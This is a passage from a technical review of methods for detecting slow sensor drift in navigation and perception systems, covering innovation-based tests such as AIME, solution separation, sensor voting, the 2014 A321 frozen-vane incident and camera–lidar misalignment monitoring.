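| 10 minutes | 22 m | 0.036 m per second |
| 30 minutes | 37 m | 0.021 m per second |

The usual drift of 0.05 m per second is too slow for the shortest window to detect, but it would probably trigger the 10-minute window after about seven minutes. Running all three windows and dividing the false-alarm probability equally among them raises λ from 4.42 to 4.65, so each alarm comes at an error only about 5% larger.

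Lee and O'Laughlin tested AIME in a simulation of an airliner that mostly had four healthy satellites and one drifting satellite in view. AIME detected a ramp of 2 m per second in the measured distance after about 5 minutes, when the distance error had reached roughly 600 m. It detected a ramp of 0.5 m per second after 10 minutes, at an error of roughly 300 m, and one of 0.1 m per second after 25 minutes, at roughly 150 m. For the slowest ramp, only the two longer averages crossed their thresholds. In a harder case with about three healthy satellites, AIME took 40 minutes to detect a ramp of 0.5 m per second. These results came from runs without random noise, and the thresholds again allowed for the degraded GPS signals of the time.

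By the time a long window raises an alarm, the filter has already absorbed much of the error. AIME can remove this error if it detects the drift within 30 minutes. It keeps an estimate from 30 minutes ago, based only on satellites that have since passed its checks. In each cycle, it starts from that estimate and reprocesses the stored data up to the present, leaving out any satellite that has failed.

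AIME was good enough for certification on Airbus A300-series aircraft, but its detection probability is hard to prove. Lee and O'Laughlin found no formula that guarantees the required 99.9% probability of detection. Litton reported that its own simulations had confirmed this probability, but Lee and O'Laughlin could not check that result because doing so would have taken far more runs than they had made.

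### Adding a rate detector to AIME

Bhatti's thesis, the source of the failure list mentioned earlier, proposes a way to speed up AIME. A second, much smaller Kalman filter estimates how fast AIME's test statistic is changing, by modeling the statistic as the position of a moving object. An alarm sounds when this rate exceeds a threshold, which can happen well before the statistic reaches AIME's limit. In simulations, this shortened the detection time by about 40%.

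The rate detector's developers later tested it on recorded data from a van with a navigation-grade inertial unit, after adding an artificial error to the measured distance to one satellite. The error grew by 0.1 m per second. The rate detector took 40 seconds to detect it, by which time it had reached 4 m. AIME's shortest window took 320 seconds, by which time the error had reached 32 m.

The result is promising, but it comes from one fault in one recording. The original rate detector worked poorly on the real data because AIME's statistic contained a constant offset that the simulations lacked. The developers added a bias state to remove the offset and tested the new version on the same recording. The rate detector also needed eight minutes to settle, while AIME needed less than two.

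A rate detector can detect drift only while the statistic is rising. Once the window contains only drifting readings, a steady ramp keeps the average innovation constant, so the average's rate of change returns to zero. A rate detector can therefore supplement AIME's thresholds but not replace them.

### A bank of sixty windows

Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, took the idea of several windows much further. They simulated an aircraft flying a racetrack-shaped course at 100 m/s and an altitude of about 10 km. Its extended Kalman filter combined inertial measurements with GPS distance and speed measurements once per second.

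After 20 minutes without a fault, the vertical position implied by the GPS signals began to drift. The error grew with the square of time, so it was very small at first. If D is the error after ten minutes, the error after t seconds is

b(t) = D (t/600)²

All the satellite signals agreed with the false position, as they might under common-cause drift, so detection depended mainly on the inertial unit.

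The simulation compared three monitors, all based on the normalised innovation squared. The first tested only the latest set of readings. The second added up all the values since the start of the flight. The third combined the first test with 60 sums, covering the last 10 seconds, the last 20 seconds and so on up to ten minutes. Each monitor had a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per second, split equally among the 61 tests in the third. Quartararo and Langel ran each case 100 times. For each monitor, they found the share of runs in which it was raising an alarm at each time after the drift began, and recorded the highest share.

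| Inertial unit | Drift after ten minutes | Latest readings only | Whole flight | Bank | Time until the bank reached 99% | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| Aviation | 500 m | 2% | 8% | 100% | 130 s | 23 m |
| Aviation | 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% | 62 s | 8 m |
| Aviation | 1,000 m | 84% | 100% | 100% | 41 s | 5 m |
| Tactical | 1,000 m | 0% | 0% | 1% | – | – |
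| Tactical | 1,250 m | 1% | 1% | 50% | – | – |
| Tactical | 1,500 m | 2% | 7% | 100% | 44 s | 8 m |
| Tactical | 2,500 m | 40% | 0% | 100% | 16 s | 2 m |
| Tactical | 3,500 m | 100% | 2% | 100% | 11 s | 1 m |
| Tactical | 4,000 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 s | 1 m |

The bank did at least as well as the other monitors in every case, and far better in the middle of each range. But the table also shows that detection fails abruptly as the drift gets smaller. With the aviation-grade unit, the bank detected a 500 m drift in every run, and in nearly all of them the error was at most 23 m when it did. When the drift was half as large, the bank missed it in more than nine runs in ten, although the error grew to 250 m. Drifts just below the detectable rate are the most dangerous, because they can continue for the whole flight.

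The drift's acceleration, 2D/600², helps explain where these limits lie. It is 0.0028 m/s² for the 500 m drift and 0.0083 m/s² for the 1,500 m drift. The initial biases of the simulated accelerometers were about 0.0009 m/s² for the aviation-grade unit and 0.009 m/s² for the tactical one. The filter can easily absorb an acceleration into its bias states if it is no larger than a plausible accelerometer bias. The filter had 20 fault-free minutes to estimate those biases, which probably explains why accelerometers ten times worse raised the smallest fully detected drift only threefold.

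Dividing the false-alarm budget equally among the tests is cautious, because their windows overlap and they tend to raise false alarms together. In a separate simulation of a billion samples, a bank of 60 tests produced 72% fewer false alarms than its budget allowed. Leaving that much of the budget unused makes the tests somewhat less sensitive than they could be.

These results come from one flight path and one shape of drift, with purely random noise in the satellite measurements and no reflections, atmospheric delays or vibration. Quartararo and Langel also did not compare their bank with signed averages. The lane example suggests that signed averages would detect a steady ramp sooner, but they might not for a drift that keeps accelerating or spreads over many measurements.

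### When the assumed noise is wrong

With the tactical unit, the whole-flight sum caught none of the 2,500 m drifts, while the test of the latest readings alone caught 40%. Quartararo and Langel had predicted from theory that the whole-flight sum would do better, but they had assumed that the filter knew the noise exactly. They suspect that a small error in the noise model, added up over 20 fault-free minutes, explains the difference.

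In one example, the test sums eight measurements per reading, with an intended false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. As the sum grows, assuming a variance 4% too small raises the real probability about a hundredfold. Assuming a variance 4% too large lowers it about a thousandfold, making the test less sensitive to real faults. By a Gaussian approximation, errors of this size appear after roughly 250 readings.

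An error in S shifts the sum in proportion to n, but the random scatter that the threshold allows for grows only with √n. In the lane example, a sum of 9,300 squares has a threshold 582 above its average. Few teams know their sensors' noise to within 4%, and if the true variance is 4% higher than S, the average sum rises by 372 without any fault, which increases the false-alarm probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 7%.

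Long sums have a second problem, even with a perfect noise model. The more healthy readings a sum contains, the larger a fault has to be for the test to detect it. In the same illustration, the test would almost certainly detect a disturbance at the 50th reading but could miss the same disturbance at the 200th. Both problems are reasons to limit window length and to run several windows.

A signed average is much less sensitive to errors in the variance. If the true variance is 4% too high, the false-alarm probability of the 312-reading average rises only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.5 in 100,000. It is sensitive to two other things:

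- Innovations may be correlated from one reading to the next, for example because reflections off a building last for several seconds. If each innovation has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it, and this fades geometrically, the false-alarm probability rises about thirtyfold.
- A small constant error elsewhere in the system looks just like drift. If tyre wear makes the wheel-speed sensor read 0.1% too high at 10 m per second, the mean innovation has a size of 0.05 m, and the false-alarm probability rises about twentyfold.

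The 1% tyre error from the earlier calculation produces a mean innovation twice as large as the drifting position sensor does, so the test would detect the tyre error first.

Noise that isn't Gaussian causes further errors in the threshold. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* cites several studies that found strongly non-Gaussian noise in satellite signals. Averaging helps because, as Gustafsson notes, a sum of many independent errors is closer to Gaussian. But this approximation is less accurate at the rare extremes that matter for a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000. In *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) model the noise as a mixture of several Gaussian distributions and transform the residuals so that a chi-square test applies again. They tested the method in a driving simulator,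 on a vehicle that finds its position with lidar and an inertial unit.

A team should measure any method's false-alarm rate on long recordings of healthy operation. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per second, a false alarm occurs about once every 28 hours, so a useful check needs several hundred hours of data.

### An alarm that can disappear again

Quartararo and Langel also predicted that, for the tactical unit and drifts of 1,000 and 1,500 m, the bank's chance of detection would rise for about 100 seconds and then fall, even though the position error kept growing. In their simulation, the filter kept using the faulty measurements even after an alarm, so its estimate gradually followed the drift.

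Software therefore needs to store the first alarm and keep it active until something other than that test clears it. If the software checks only whether the test is currently in alarm, it may treat the fault as gone when the filter has merely adapted to it.

For filters that estimate velocity without motion sensors, even the best window may detect drift too late. With the alpha-beta filter from the earlier example, the signed sum of the innovations never rises above about half its standard deviation, whatever window is used, and an alarm requires 4.42 standard deviations.

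One remedy is to make the filter follow the drift less closely. In *Enhanced Fault Detection and Exclusion in GNSS/INS Integrated Navigation Systems*, Patan and Ustoglu adjust the gain within a sliding window, using a weighting function that reduces the influence of suspicious measurements. This leaves more of a ramp in the innovations, where a cumulative test can detect it, but as with any low gain, the filter relies more on its prediction.

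### Recent tests on drones

Modeling a specific fault can also make a test more sensitive. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) applies methods from particle physics to drones with damaged propeller blades. Its test calculates how much better a model of a damaged drone explains the data than a model of a healthy one, and smooths the result over time. With thresholds set to detect 80% of the damage, the test had a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with 55% for CUSUM. The two methods performed much more similarly on a second dataset, in which the damage caused stronger vibration.

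Blade damage is a different problem from slow sensor drift, and the method needs a model of the fault. A false-alarm rate of 20% may be acceptable for deciding which drone to inspect, but is far too high for software that interrupts a flight.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes a monitor that compares the predicted changes in a drone's state with the observed ones and combines the differences over a time window. In simulated PX4 flights with a gradually growing inertial bias, the monitor gave a warning several seconds before the drone became visibly unstable. It raised no false alarms in normal flight or during aggressive manoeuvres.

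A few seconds may be enough to start a landing. The monitor's threshold adapts to changing conditions, which helps avoid false alarms during manoeuvres, but a threshold that adapts to recent data could also rise with a slow enough drift. The simulated bias caused visible instability, but the drift in the lane example never would.

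## Comparing the estimate with an independent reference

A fusion filter follows a drifting sensor, so its innovations show only a little of the drift, and tests on them are slow to detect it. An independent reference is a measurement or estimate that the suspect sensor has not influenced, such as a second positioning system or an inertial unit that runs without corrections. If the sensor drifts and the reference does not, the difference between them keeps growing. Hitomi's Sun sensors could have served as such a reference if its software had used them.

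### A disagreement that keeps growing

Suppose the lane vehicle has a reference position that is correct on average. Let d(k) be the position sensor's reading minus the reference, k readings after the drift begins:

d(k) = rk + noise

Suppose the noise in this difference has a standard deviation σ of 1 m. At the usual drift rate, the mean difference grows as fast as the sensor's error, while the mean innovation stays at 0.25 m.

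Even a simple limit on each difference works well here. For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per reading, the limit is 4.42 m. The mean difference reaches this limit after 88 seconds, sooner than any of the cumulative tests on the innovations raises an alarm.

A likelihood test is faster still. For each reading, it calculates how much more probable the observed difference is under a ramp than with a healthy sensor, and it adds up the logarithms of these ratios. For Gaussian noise, the sum is

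L(n) = Σ [rk d(k) − (rk)²/2] / σ²

Under the ramp, d(k) averages rk, so each term averages (rk)²/(2σ²). The squares of the numbers from 1 to n add up to about n³/3, which gives

average of L(n) ≈ r²n³ / (6σ²)

CUSUM is the same kind of test for a constant shift. Its threshold of 46 m corresponds to ln N, or 11.5, on this scale, where N is the 100,000 readings between false alarms. The average reaches that threshold when

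n ≈ (6σ² ln N / r²)^(1/3)

Comparing the estimate with an independent reference detects the drift after about 30 readings, when the sensor is wrong by 1.5 m. CUSUM needed about 370 readings, by which time the error had reached 18 m. The evidence for a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of readings, n, but here it grows with n³ because the difference between the estimate and the reference increases, on average, with each reading.

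The calculation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from reading to reading and of known size, and that the reference has no lasting error. The test does not need the start time of the drift, because the software can keep a separate sum for each possible start and use the largest.

The drift rate affects this test much less than it affects CUSUM. With a ramp half as fast as expected, this test triggers after about 50 seconds, at 1.25 m of error, while CUSUM took 37 minutes. Sums that start some time into the drift begin with a difference already above zero, which makes up for the lower rate.

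### When the reference drifts too

If the reference drifts at a rate u, the difference grows at r − u. The alarm comes sooner if the reference drifts in the opposite direction to the estimate, and later if it drifts in the same direction. If both drift at the same rate, perhaps from a common cause, the difference never grows.

Even a healthy reference has errors, so the test has to allow for them. Suppose the reference is a position calculated from motion sensors alone, and its error changes by a small random amount every second. The next table shows the likelihood calculation for a test that models this random change.

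| Standard deviation of the change per second | Time to alarm | Sensor error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 s | 1.5 m |
| 0.02 m | 36 s | 1.8 m |
| 0.1 m | 107 s | 5.3 m |
| 0.2 m | about 6 minutes | 19 m |

The last row is almost the same as CUSUM's result on the innovations. This is because the lane vehicle's filter already assumes a motion error of 0.2 m per second (Q is 0.04 m²), and if that assumption is right, its innovations contain the same information as the raw difference between the position sensor and the motion sensors.

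In theory, running the same motion sensors without corrections therefore doesn't raise an alarm any sooner. A faster alarm needs a reference that is more accurate than the filter's prediction, such as a better inertial unit or a second positioning system. An uncorrected copy can still be useful in practice because its disagreement with the drifting sensor doesn't fade. After ten minutes, the drifting sensor is wrong by 30 m, while the reference has typically wandered by 5 m.

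Steady errors in the reference are harder to allow for. If tyre wear makes the wheel-speed sensor read 0.1% too high, the reference drifts by 0.01 m per second when the vehicle travels at 10 m per second. The likelihood test that assumes a perfect reference would then raise a false alarm in less than two minutes, even with a healthy position sensor. The designer can raise the threshold over time to allow for such errors, but the test then misses drifts slower than the allowance.

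Another option is to reset the reference to the position sensor at regular intervals. This removes the reference's own error but copies the sensor's error into it. With a reset every 20 seconds, the mean difference in the lane example would never exceed 1 m.

Lee and O'Laughlin simulate an airliner that keeps satellite errors out of its inertial system. A separate processor calculates the corrections and applies them to the inertial system's output, but never feeds them back. The raw inertial position therefore remains available as an independent reference. The corrected position is not independent because it includes corrections based on satellite data.

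### Solution separation

Often any of several sources could be the faulty one, so none of them can serve as a permanent reference. Solution separation creates a reference for each source by leaving that source out. Honeywell proposed the method for aircraft in 1995, and Lee and O'Laughlin describe how it works when the sources are satellites:

1. One filter uses all the satellites. Other filters run in parallel, and each leaves out a different satellite.
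2. The software calculates the separation, which is the horizontal distance between the full filter's position and each subset filter's position.
3. For each subset, it calculates the standard deviation that the separation should have in normal operation. The threshold D is a multiple of this figure, chosen to keep false alarms to one in 100,000 hours.
4. If any separation exceeds its threshold, the software raises an alarm.
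5. For each subset, it also calculates a bound A, which is 3.09 times the standard deviation of that subset's position error. A healthy subset stays within this bound with a probability of 99.9%.
6. The protection level is the largest value of D + A among the subsets.

The protection level is a bound that the position error exceeds without an alarm only with a small stated probability. Suppose one satellite is faulty. The estimate computed without that satellite is unaffected by the fault, so its error is almost certainly below a bound A. If there is no alarm, the full estimate is within the threshold D of that estimate, so the full estimate's error is almost certainly below D + A.

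This reasoning holds for a spike, a ramp or any other shape of fault, but it assumes that only one satellite is faulty and that the filters' variances are correct.

For example, suppose the lane vehicle has two position sensors, each with the usual noise variance of 0.80 m². The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.33 m with both sensors and 0.40 m with one. When both filters are optimal, the variance of the separation between their estimates is the one-sensor variance minus the two-sensor variance, so the separation has a standard deviation of 0.23 m.

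Splitting the false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 between the two tests gives a D of 1.04 m. A is 1.24 m, so the protection level is 2.3 m. If one sensor drifts at the usual rate, the full estimate drifts at half that rate, and the separation crosses the threshold after about 44 seconds. By then the drifting sensor is wrong by 2.2 m and the full estimate by 1.0 m.

The alarm does not show which sensor is drifting. The full estimate lies roughly midway between the two subset estimates, so both separations are about the same size. Any comparison between two equally trusted sources has this limit. With a third position sensor, the software could find the faulty one, because the other two would still agree when the faulty sensor was left out.

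All the filters in this example also use the same motion sensors. An error in those sensors shifts all the estimates in the same direction and hardly changes the differences between them, so detecting it requires a separate test.

### What a guaranteed bound costs

In Lee and O'Laughlin's simulations with four healthy satellites in view, solution separation detected ramps about as quickly as AIME, the method that averages innovations over several windows. Both took about 25 minutes to detect a ramp of 0.1 m per second, and both always excluded the faulty satellite.

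The methods differed mainly in what happened after they detected the fault. When solution separation excluded the satellite with the 0.1 m per second ramp, its protection level rose to 1,700 m, above the 555 m alert limit for the type of landing approach in question. The aircraft therefore could not have used that approach for almost 45 minutes, even though its software had found and removed the fault.

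| Situation | Highest protection level, solution separation | Highest protection level, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, few satellites in view | over 550 m | under 250 m |
| Ramp of 0.1 m per second | 1,700 m | over 400 m |
| Ramp of 0.5 m per second | over 1,800 m | under 420 m |
| Ramp of 2 m per second | over 1,800 m | over 900 m |
| Ramp of 1 m per second, three healthy satellites | almost 3,800 m | 1,900 m |

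The protection level rises because few satellites remain. With four left, each subset filter uses only three. Computing a position from satellites alone requires four, so each filter depends heavily on the inertial system.

AIME's lower figures are less well supported because its protection level comes from an unproven formula. Solution separation has a proof but is more often unavailable. Lee and O'Laughlin were exploring ways to combine the two methods.

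Both methods became slow when only three healthy satellites were in view. Solution separation took 32.5 minutes to detect a ramp of 0.5 m per second that began ten minutes into such a period, not much less than AIME's 40 minutes.

Lee and O'Laughlin suspected that AIME could miss ramps slower than 0.1 m per second if satellites were scarce for an hour or more. They thought GPS's operators would probably detect such slow faults first. The clock ramp of October 2022, which lasted more than eight hours in all, shows how long detection can take. A distance error of around ten metres hardly matters to an airliner with an alert limit of 555 m, but it could put a car in the wrong lane.

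### Several satellites wrong at once

Leaving out one satellite at a time doesn't work if two are faulty, because every subset still contains at least one of them. More than one satellite can be faulty at once. For example, between 28 May and 2 June 2002, a wrong correction for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, caused distance errors of up to 16 m on several GPS satellites.

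A system can check for simultaneous faults by leaving out each possible combination of satellites in turn, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 satellites, there are 20 ways to leave out one, 190 to leave out two and 1,140 to leave out three. Designers therefore limit the number of simultaneous faults they consider, choosing a limit high enough that the probability of exceeding it is negligible.

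Splitting the false-alarm probability among more tests raises the thresholds only moderately. For a total probability of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 5.0 standard deviations with 20 tests and about 5.5 with 210. The greater drawbacks are the computing time and the lower accuracy of subsets with fewer satellites.

*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing time for single faults. The software leaves out one satellite, calculates the position from the others and predicts the missing satellite's measurement. It then compares this prediction with the actual measurement instead of comparing two positions. For several faults at once, it combines these differences into errors in the east, north and up directions. The paper proves that the method monitors as well as solution separation. In simulations, it cut the median processing time by up to 59% with GPS alone,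 but saved little with GPS and Galileo together, where combinations of several faults are more common.

The method also accounts for non-Gaussian satellite errors. In worldwide simulations based on real error data, the vertical protection level with GPS alone stayed below 45 m in 99.5% of cases, compared with 50 m for methods that assume Gaussian errors.

Adding Galileo satellites made the Gaussian methods worse, with protection levels above 60 m. Large errors were more common in the Galileo data than in a Gaussian distribution with the same typical error, so a Gaussian model needed a much larger standard deviation to cover them. The non-Gaussian model fit these errors better and kept the protection level below 40 m.

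Yan and colleagues return to ordinary solution separation when a whole constellation is faulty. Without any Galileo satellites, for example, the software can't determine the offset between the receiver's clock and Galileo's, so it can't predict the missing measurements.

Their method tests the measurements from each moment separately. No filter can absorb the drift before the test, but the test doesn't combine evidence over time, so it misses a slow ramp until the error is large enough to stand out in a single set of measurements.

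### Voting among three or more sensors

When several sensors measure the same quantity, software can compare their readings directly. *AMZ Driverless* (Kabzan, Valls and colleagues, 2019) describes such a check on a driverless racing car from ETH Zurich. The car measures its motion with an optical ground-speed sensor, a satellite receiver, an inertial unit and sensors in the wheel motors. A chi-square test on single readings detected outliers flawlessly, but it detected drift only after a long time, when the error was already large.

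The team therefore added a variance check. For n sensors that measure the same quantity, the software calculates

V = Σ (zᵢ − μ)²

where zᵢ is the reading of sensor i and μ is the mean of all the readings. If V exceeds a limit, the software rejects the sensor that contributes most to it at that moment. The filter's estimate does not appear in the formula, so the filter can't hide the drift by following it.

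If one of three noise-free sensors is wrong by b, the mean is wrong by b/3, so the faulty reading is 2b/3 from the mean and the two healthy ones are each b/3 from it. After squaring, the faulty sensor accounts for two thirds of V. With only two sensors, each reading is b/2 from the mean and contributes half of V, so the check needs more than two sensors to work well.

Rejecting a sensor is useful only if the system can continue without it. Kabzan and colleagues calculated which losses the car could tolerate. Without either the ground-speed sensor or the satellite receiver, the remaining sensors still determine the full motion. If the inertial unit fails as well, the estimate has to rely on the assumption that the wheels barely slip, which is reliable only below 6 m per second, so the check protects the car less at higher speeds.

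A vote also needs sources that fail independently. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor for a small rover that stops before it hits an obstacle. The monitor calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle in five ways, from signals including lidar, sonar and a depth camera, and compares the results. A fault in the lidar affects three of the five results, so a simple majority vote would favour the faulty lidar. Counting each physical sensor once would prevent this, but sensors that drift for the same reason could still form a false majority.

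### Working out which module failed

A self-driving car's sensors and software modules rarely measure exactly the same quantity, but their outputs overlap. For example, the camera, lidar and radar should all detect the same car ahead. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises such comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which connects each test to the possible failures it covers.

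Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. A faulty camera is the simplest explanation, but the results would be the same if the lidar and radar were wrong in the same way. Software that looks for the smallest set of failures will identify the camera as faulty in both cases.

Antonante and colleagues give conditions under which software can always identify the failed parts. For tests that each compare two parts, and that may pass if both are wrong, one of the conditions is

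κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where κ is the number of simultaneous failures and N is the number of possible failures in the graph. If each source can fail in one way, two sources allow no guaranteed identification, three allow one failure and five allow two. The other conditions require enough tests between the parts. If a test can also pass when only one of the two parts is wrong, the guarantee disappears altogether. Slow drift can easily cause this, because a small error stays within the test's tolerance.

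In practice, tests also give false alarms, so the software can instead calculate which failures are most likely, using probabilities learned from examples. Antonante and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They used 18 tests to compare the obstacles reported by the camera, lidar, radar and fusion module.

The probabilistic method correctly classified 93.3% of possible failures as present or absent. A much simpler rule, which always attributes a disagreement between two modules to the one lower in a fixed reliability ranking, reached 92.4%. These accuracy figures overstate performance because most possible failures are absent at any given moment. About 85% of the failures that the probabilistic method reported were real, and it detected 67% of the real ones.

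Raising an alarm after any failed test correctly identified whether something was wrong in 89% of cases. The probabilistic method was right in 77%, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could therefore use the simple rule to raise the alarm and the probabilistic method to find the cause.

In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected it, and the disagreement triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm stopped briefly after the deer left the radar's field of view, because the camera and the lidar both missed the deer, so their outputs matched and the test passed.

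These tests were designed to catch missed, misplaced or wrongly classified obstacles, and the position test tolerates differences of up to 2.5 m. If the camera and lidar slowly moved out of alignment, an obstacle 50 m away would fail the position test only once their angles differed by almost 3 degrees. Averaging the signed position differences over many obstacles should reveal a much smaller misalignment.

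### When the majority is wrong

On 5 November 2014, the computers on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board accepted the readings of two faulty sensors and rejected those of a healthy one because the faulty two agreed. The aircraft had three vanes that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, describes how two of the vanes froze about eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, in air at −35 °C. From then on, the computers recorded a constant value of about 4.5 degrees from both.

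A frozen vane causes slow drift because its error starts at zero and grows as the true angle moves away from the frozen value. The two vanes had frozen at nearly the same angle, so their readings continued to agree.

If the angle of attack becomes too large, the wings can stall. The A321's software therefore lowers the nose when the measured angle exceeds a limit that decreases as the aircraft flies faster. As the aircraft accelerated, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the value in the computer. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the software immediately pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot had pulled the control stick back by up to three quarters of its range. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

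The flight control computers compared each vane with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed by too much. About a minute after the descent began, they rejected the only working vane. When two of three sensors share an error b, the mean is wrong by 2b/3. The healthy reading is 2b/3 from the mean and the faulty ones are b/3 from it, so the healthy sensor crosses the limit first.

As long as the computers accepted the first two vanes, they based further calculations on those two alone and used the third only for the comparison. Keeping the healthy vane would therefore not have helped by itself.

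The crew first switched off the air data unit connected to the healthy vane, which changed nothing, and then switched it back on. Technicians on the ground looked at the three values and suspected that the first two vanes had frozen. Almost an hour after the descent, the crew switched off one of the two affected units. This put the flight controls into a simpler mode without the protection, and the aircraft landed safely.

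According to Flight Safety Foundation, the same two vanes had also frozen on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008, because water had entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. After the A321 incident, EASA's *Navigation* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, dealt with replacing the sensors. A 2016 rule published by the US Department of Transportation required flight control software that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. Another software upgrade followed in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019), after reports of multiple blocked vanes.

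A majority vote among sensors is less reliable the more often those sensors fail together. Suppose each of three sensors drifts in one mission in a thousand, and a shared cause makes two particular sensors drift alike in one mission in ten thousand. If those two agree with each other but disagree with the third, the probability that the third is the healthy one is about one in ten. Without the shared cause, it would be less than one in a thousand.

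A reference based on different physics can reveal such a false majority. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is the aircraft's pitch minus the angle of its flight path, and an inertial system can provide both. Wind limits the accuracy, because a vertical wind of 1 m per second changes the angle of attack by about 0.3 degrees for an aircraft flying at 200 m per second. That is as much as the excess that triggered the protection on the A321. But gusts largely average out over several minutes, and the two vanes had been frozen for about seven minutes before the aircraft began to descend.

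## Monitoring learned components and estimates without a fault model

The tests described so far need prior knowledge, such as how noisy a healthy sensor is or which other source to trust. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a neural network that combines camera and lidar data, and the noise figures inside a complete state estimator are often wrong. Engineers can still record how the system behaves when it is healthy and look for deviations from that record. Such monitors can react to faults that nobody listed in advance, but most of the evidence for them comes from sudden or fixed-size changes.

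### How camera–lidar fusion gets worse

The alignment between camera and lidar changes on real vehicles, but engineers usually estimate it once and then treat it as constant (*Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, 2026).

*MambaFusion* (2026) measured the effect of such a change by rotating the camera's assumed direction by increasing angles, leaving the lidar data unchanged, and scoring the network's detections at each angle. The score, NDS, combines how reliably a network finds objects with its errors in their position, size, direction and speed. At 0.5 degrees, which the paper calls a realistic drift for vehicles in the field, the network kept 96.7% of its original score. An extra module that learns to match camera features with lidar features raised this to 98.1%. At 2 degrees, the module improved the score by 6.5 points, which roughly halved the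 drop in score.

A team that tracks only average performance could easily miss a 3% loss. But the same half-degree error shifts the estimated position of an object 50 m away by 44 cm, and the average gives little indication of whether that object was a pedestrian at the kerb.

The effect also depends on which sensor has moved. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) compared four fusion networks under sideways rotation of either the lidar or the camera. Turning the lidar by 3 degrees leaves the same angle between the two sensors as turning the camera by 3 degrees the other way. But detection became much worse with the misaligned lidar and hardly changed with the misaligned camera, because these networks rely mainly on the lidar to locate objects. A monitor that measures only the angle between the sensors can't distinguish the two cases. Software that always corrects the lidar to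 match the camera can make detection worse if the camera moved.

Delays show the same imbalance. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a lidar delay of a single frame cut one network's detection precision by 55% to 88%, depending on the type of object, while camera delays had almost no effect. Many lidars deliver ten frames per second, so one frame is a tenth of a second. A clock with the Patriot's drift rate would take about 29 hours to drift that far. The experiment used only whole-frame delays, so it doesn't show how precision changes while the delay is still shorter than one frame.

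*DepthFusion* (2025) tests a network that adjusts how it fuses sensor data according to the distance of objects. A light version of the network lost 4.6 points of NDS, from about 73 to 69, averaged over bad weather, missing data, misalignment and other disturbances. Weather alone did less harm, lowering the score by less than 3 points.

All these experiments apply a fixed disturbance to recorded data and measure its effect, so they do not show whether anything on the vehicle would detect an error as it grew.

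Tahiraj and colleagues also built a detector for a misaligned lidar that needs no other sensor. When a vehicle drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight backwards in the lidar data. If the lidar points sideways by an angle α, they also seem to move sideways, by

s = d sin α

where d is the distance driven. For half a degree and 10 m, s is about 9 cm. A neural network then decides from the whole pattern of movement whether the lidar is misaligned and about which axis.

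The team trained the detector on fixed errors between 0.5 and 5 degrees, so a slow drift could stay below that range for a long time. The method also has to ignore moving objects. The team removed them using the dataset's hand-made labels, which a car on the road doesn't have.

### Scoring one frame at a time

A detector of unfamiliar input scores each frame by how much it differs from the network's training data. The score might be the network's uncertainty about its output, or how improbable the frame is under a model of the training data. If the score exceeds a limit, the software flags the frame. This works well for clearly strange input, such as a camera image that suddenly turns white.

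A detector that compares each frame's score with a fixed limit works badly for drift. Suppose the scores of healthy frames follow a Gaussian distribution, and the designer sets the limit so that 1% of them exceed it. Dirt then slowly collects on the lens and raises the average score by half a standard deviation. The detector now flags 3.4% of frames and still accepts the rest.

The evidence of drift is spread over many frames. Among 1,000 independent frames, the detector would flag about 34 instead of the 10 expected without drift, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, accordingly separates detecting unusual single readings from testing whether the stream as a whole has changed.

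### Comparing two windows

The most direct way to test a stream is to compare recent scores with older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this without assuming any particular distribution. For every value x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each window, F₁(x) and F₂(x), and takes the largest difference:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For two windows of 500 independent scores each, a healthy system exceeds D = 0.123 in only about one comparison in a thousand.

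Suppose the system scores one frame per second and the dirt raises the average by one standard deviation over 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. If the software compares the latest 500 scores with the 500 before them, their averages differ by 0.05 standard deviations. Apart from noise, D then stays at about 0.02 however dirty the lens becomes. If the software instead compares the latest scores with 500 scores from a clean lens, the difference keeps growing and reaches the limit after about 56 minutes.

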